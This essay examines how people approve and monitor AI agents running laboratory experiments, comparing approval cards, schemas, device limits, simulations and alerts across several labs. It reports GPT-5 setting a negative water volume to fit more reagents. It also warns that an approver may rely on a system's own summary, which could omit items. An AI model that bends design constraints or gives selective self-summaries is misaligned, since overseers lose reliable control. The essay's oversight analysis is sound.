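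During the real experiment, software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 requests to use a tool. In one, the agent tried to run a measurement before the researcher had enabled execution. Others would have queued the same well twice or competed with another user for the instrument. These checks seem useful, but Liu and colleagues describe them as operational rather than chemical. They control which actions reach the instrument, so a pointless or hazardous experiment could still pass.

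The approved card also stopped matching the experiment. About 20 minutes after approving it, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new number went directly into the stored record without a second approval. Another 12 injections, most of them made before the approval, didn't count towards the maximum. This did no harm, because the researcher wanted the larger number, but anyone who later looked only at the card would misunderstand what had been authorized.

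The researcher could follow the run on a live display of the wells and a log of every tool call. The longest gap between the researcher's messages was almost eight and a half hours. During that time, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The system has an emergency stop, but nobody used it during the experiment, so its value in a real emergency is untested.

Asking for approval more often can also make review less careful. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for computational research that lets users choose how much an agent may do alone. By default, the agent edits files in the user's project without asking, but the user has to confirm every workflow before it runs. In the Toronto experiment, this policy would have prompted the researcher for each of the 20 injections in the approved series. Most of the prompts would have looked alike, and by the tenth the researcher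 might well have been clicking without reading. A single card avoids this problem, provided that any change to the limits produces a new card.

### Limits that people set in advance

In the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiments, people set the limits before GPT-5 designed anything, and Smith and colleagues don't describe anyone approving individual plates. The structured record for each plate was a JSON file listing 78 mixtures, in four copies each, plus the controls. A schema checked the layout, the number of copies, the permitted volumes and whether each reagent was available. Because some designs failed, the researchers had GPT-5 generate twice as many as they needed.

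They then had to choose among the designs that passed. For some rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and criticised each design, but its scores didn't clearly predict which designs would do well. For two rounds, covering 110 of the 480 plates, the researchers used no scores, so the schema was the only filter. This relied heavily on the schema, though the mixtures cost little and a bad plate endangered nobody.

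People did read GPT-5's laboratory notebook, which it wrote in ordinary language and which contained its analysis of earlier results and its reasons for the next designs. In early entries, GPT-5 criticised the variation between copies of the same mixture, which exceeded 40% on some plates. Ginkgo's staff changed several reagent stocks so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. The notebook is a good example of a text version helping people to improve an experiment, although it helped them after a run rather than before one.

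GPT-5 also suggested so many new reagents, across so many notebook entries, that the researchers asked it to analyse and rank its own suggestions. This was a reasonable way to save time when choosing reagents. It would be riskier for an approval, because the approver would be relying on a summary from the system under review, and the summary could omit an item that needed attention.

Two accounts may describe the same faulty design. Smith and colleagues report that they found the plate with the oversized reactions only after running it. GPT-5 had changed the buffer volume to make room for more reagents. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, OpenAI's Joy Jiao recalls that GPT-5 set the amount of water to a negative number to fit in as many reagents as it could. According to the article, Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran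 the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume.

If the article is right, at least one person caught an error that passed the schema's checks, and the run still went ahead. The technicians may have had good reasons, since a slightly larger reaction can give useful data. But a reviewer who finds a fault needs a clear way to stop the run or send the design back, and the record should show who decided to continue. The researchers later added a rule to the schema to block the buffer error, so similar designs should now fail automatically.

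The Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification that lets AI agents operate equipment such as microscopes and pipetting robots, puts safety limits in a description of each device. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic says each device gets a driver, a piece of software that accepts simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The user adds facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, by writing them in ordinary language or answering an agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

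A reviewer who checks the reference file carefully once can protect every later experiment on that device, but a wrong limit affects all of them too. The file also can't include what a particular experiment needs. For example, the limits for a qPCR instrument would have to allow 72 °C because many PCR programs use it.

An agent can also turn what it has learned into a script. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the beam through a camera, and then wrote a program that aligned the laser with a single command. A supervisor can review a fixed script once and reuse it, which is easier than following an agent that reasons through each adjustment. But anyone who later approves a run may see only the command and not the steps it runs.

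Some decisions can't appear on an approval screen, because the agent makes them during the run. At the University of Washington, a doctoral student used the standard to have an agent monitor the rising signal in a qPCR run and stop the run at the right moment. A supervisor could approve the stopping rule before the run, but not the exact number of cycles.

Anthropic says the work still requires expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to tell Claude that foam in the liquid, not a software bug, had caused errors with some protein samples. A reviewer who received only error messages and code might have made the same mistake, so images of the samples could be as useful as the structured record. The announcement describes device limits and monitoring, but no standard screen for approving an experiment.

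### Simulated decks and long runs

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, posted on 16 October 2026, describes agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and use the results to plan the next round. A system called VERID provides the structured record for the robots' work. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, it keeps a digital twin of the robot's deck, the surface that holds the plates and tips. The twin includes the robot arm's position, the liquid and volume in each well, and the number of tips left. Before a command goes to the robot, software checks that a tip won't hit anything or draw up air from an empty well, and that the container is the right kind.

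On the qPCR plate, the check for empty containers should catch the shortage of master mix. If the software checks the whole plan first, the supervisor learns about the shortage before the robot uses any reagents. If it checks each command just before sending it, the robot will already have filled 20 wells by the time the shortage is found. A supervisor would want to know which kind of check a tick stands for.

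Checking the deck for tip collisions can't reveal a missing control, as one of Google's own experiments shows. While screening molecules meant to bind the muscle protein myoglobin, the system concluded that it had found a better one. Adding a control showed that the molecule didn't really recognise the target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. A scientist reading the original plan could have asked where the control was.

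Google still has scientists review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots, and calls the system a research prototype. It keeps video and a log of the robot's actions, which help people trace a problem afterwards. 张 doesn't describe how a plan looks to the scientist who checks it, though the plan's appearance could greatly affect what the scientist finds.

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has drawn more direct criticism over human review. The preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first described it, and *Nature* published the work in November 2026. A user requests an experiment in ordinary language, and several AI agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the protocol and write the code. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that each instrument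 has a plain-language description and a standard code interface, which show the agents what it can do and how to call it. Software checks the programs, tracks the state of the instruments and schedules the work.

AutoDNA also runs the generated code in a simulation first. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, suggests that this might catch an attempt to measure a sample before it is in the instrument. PRISM's simulation caught similar errors.

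The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks told *Nature* that AutoDNA has too little human involvement once an experiment begins: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that such a laboratory would need steps at which a person explicitly authorizes the work, and a way to monitor and pause experiments. Turner points out that people prepared reagents, helped after some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results in the demonstrations. None of those jobs requires checking the protocol before it runs.

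Lucks's criticism seems fair, but an authorization step helps only if the person has something manageable to read. In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back, which took 11,382 hardware operations. Reading them all at five seconds each would take almost 16 hours. The person would need a much shorter version, perhaps the protocol in words and the assumptions the agents made. Chen's reply, as reported, leaves open what that version should contain.

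### Records, templates and alerts

Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments remotely for customers, stores each one as a structured object. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Protocol]* documents fields for the samples, volumes, temperatures and times. Most of these fields have a fixed unit, so the finished record couldn't give a volume as just "2". Volumes must also be greater than zero, which would rule out a negative amount of water, but the 72 °C would pass, as it would with other schemas.

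The object also includes the protocol's author, its current status, the checkpoints it has passed and a log from the pipetting robot. Its "DateConfirmed" field holds the date when the protocol first entered processing or a backlog, so it isn't evidence that anybody reviewed the contents. A laboratory that wanted such evidence would also need to store who approved the protocol and which version or view they saw.

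A new protocol can take its default settings from an earlier one, and the new protocol object links to that template. A supervisor who trusts the template could then review only the differences, although any mistake in the template would carry over to every copy. The laboratory can also measure the volumes of prepared samples and update the record before the experiment starts. For a batch of master mix, replacing the planned volume with the measured one would make any later check for a shortage more reliable.

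When experiments run day and night, a person may see only what goes wrong. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets an email and a chat message. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

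Alerts work well for faults that stop a robot, such as a jammed rack, but scientific mistakes usually don't stop it, and a doubtful interpretation triggers no alert. A 2023 paper about the A-Lab needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether its materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. In biology, *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) warns of silent failures, contamination and mixed-up samples that can spoil a sound plan. It proposes that instruments report evidence that software can check, while people interpret the results and make the decisions with serious consequences. Under a rule like that, a supervisor would see an expensive or hazardous run even if no alert had gone off.

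### What approvers catch

There seem to be no published figures for how many errors the approvers in any of these laboratories catch. The 12 refusals in Toronto came from software, so they don't measure what approvers catch. The two flawed plates at Ginkgo don't give a detection rate either, and it isn't clear whether anyone noticed one of the flaws before the run.

The closest thing to a test of reviewers came after the Toronto experiment. Three organic chemists independently examined the agent's identification of the dye and judged that it fitted the evidence. The researchers then made a pure sample of the dye, and its measurements matched. This confirmed the chemists' judgment, but because the agent's identification was correct, the review did not test whether they could find a mistake.

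A proper test would need few resources, because Liu and colleagues already have a simulator that returns stored measurements without using the instrument. Researchers could give experienced chemists a mix of sound approval cards and cards with a planted fault, such as the wrong objective or method. They could count how many faulty cards the chemists approve and how many sound ones they reject. They could also show half of the chemists a green tick on every card to test whether the tick makes them less careful.
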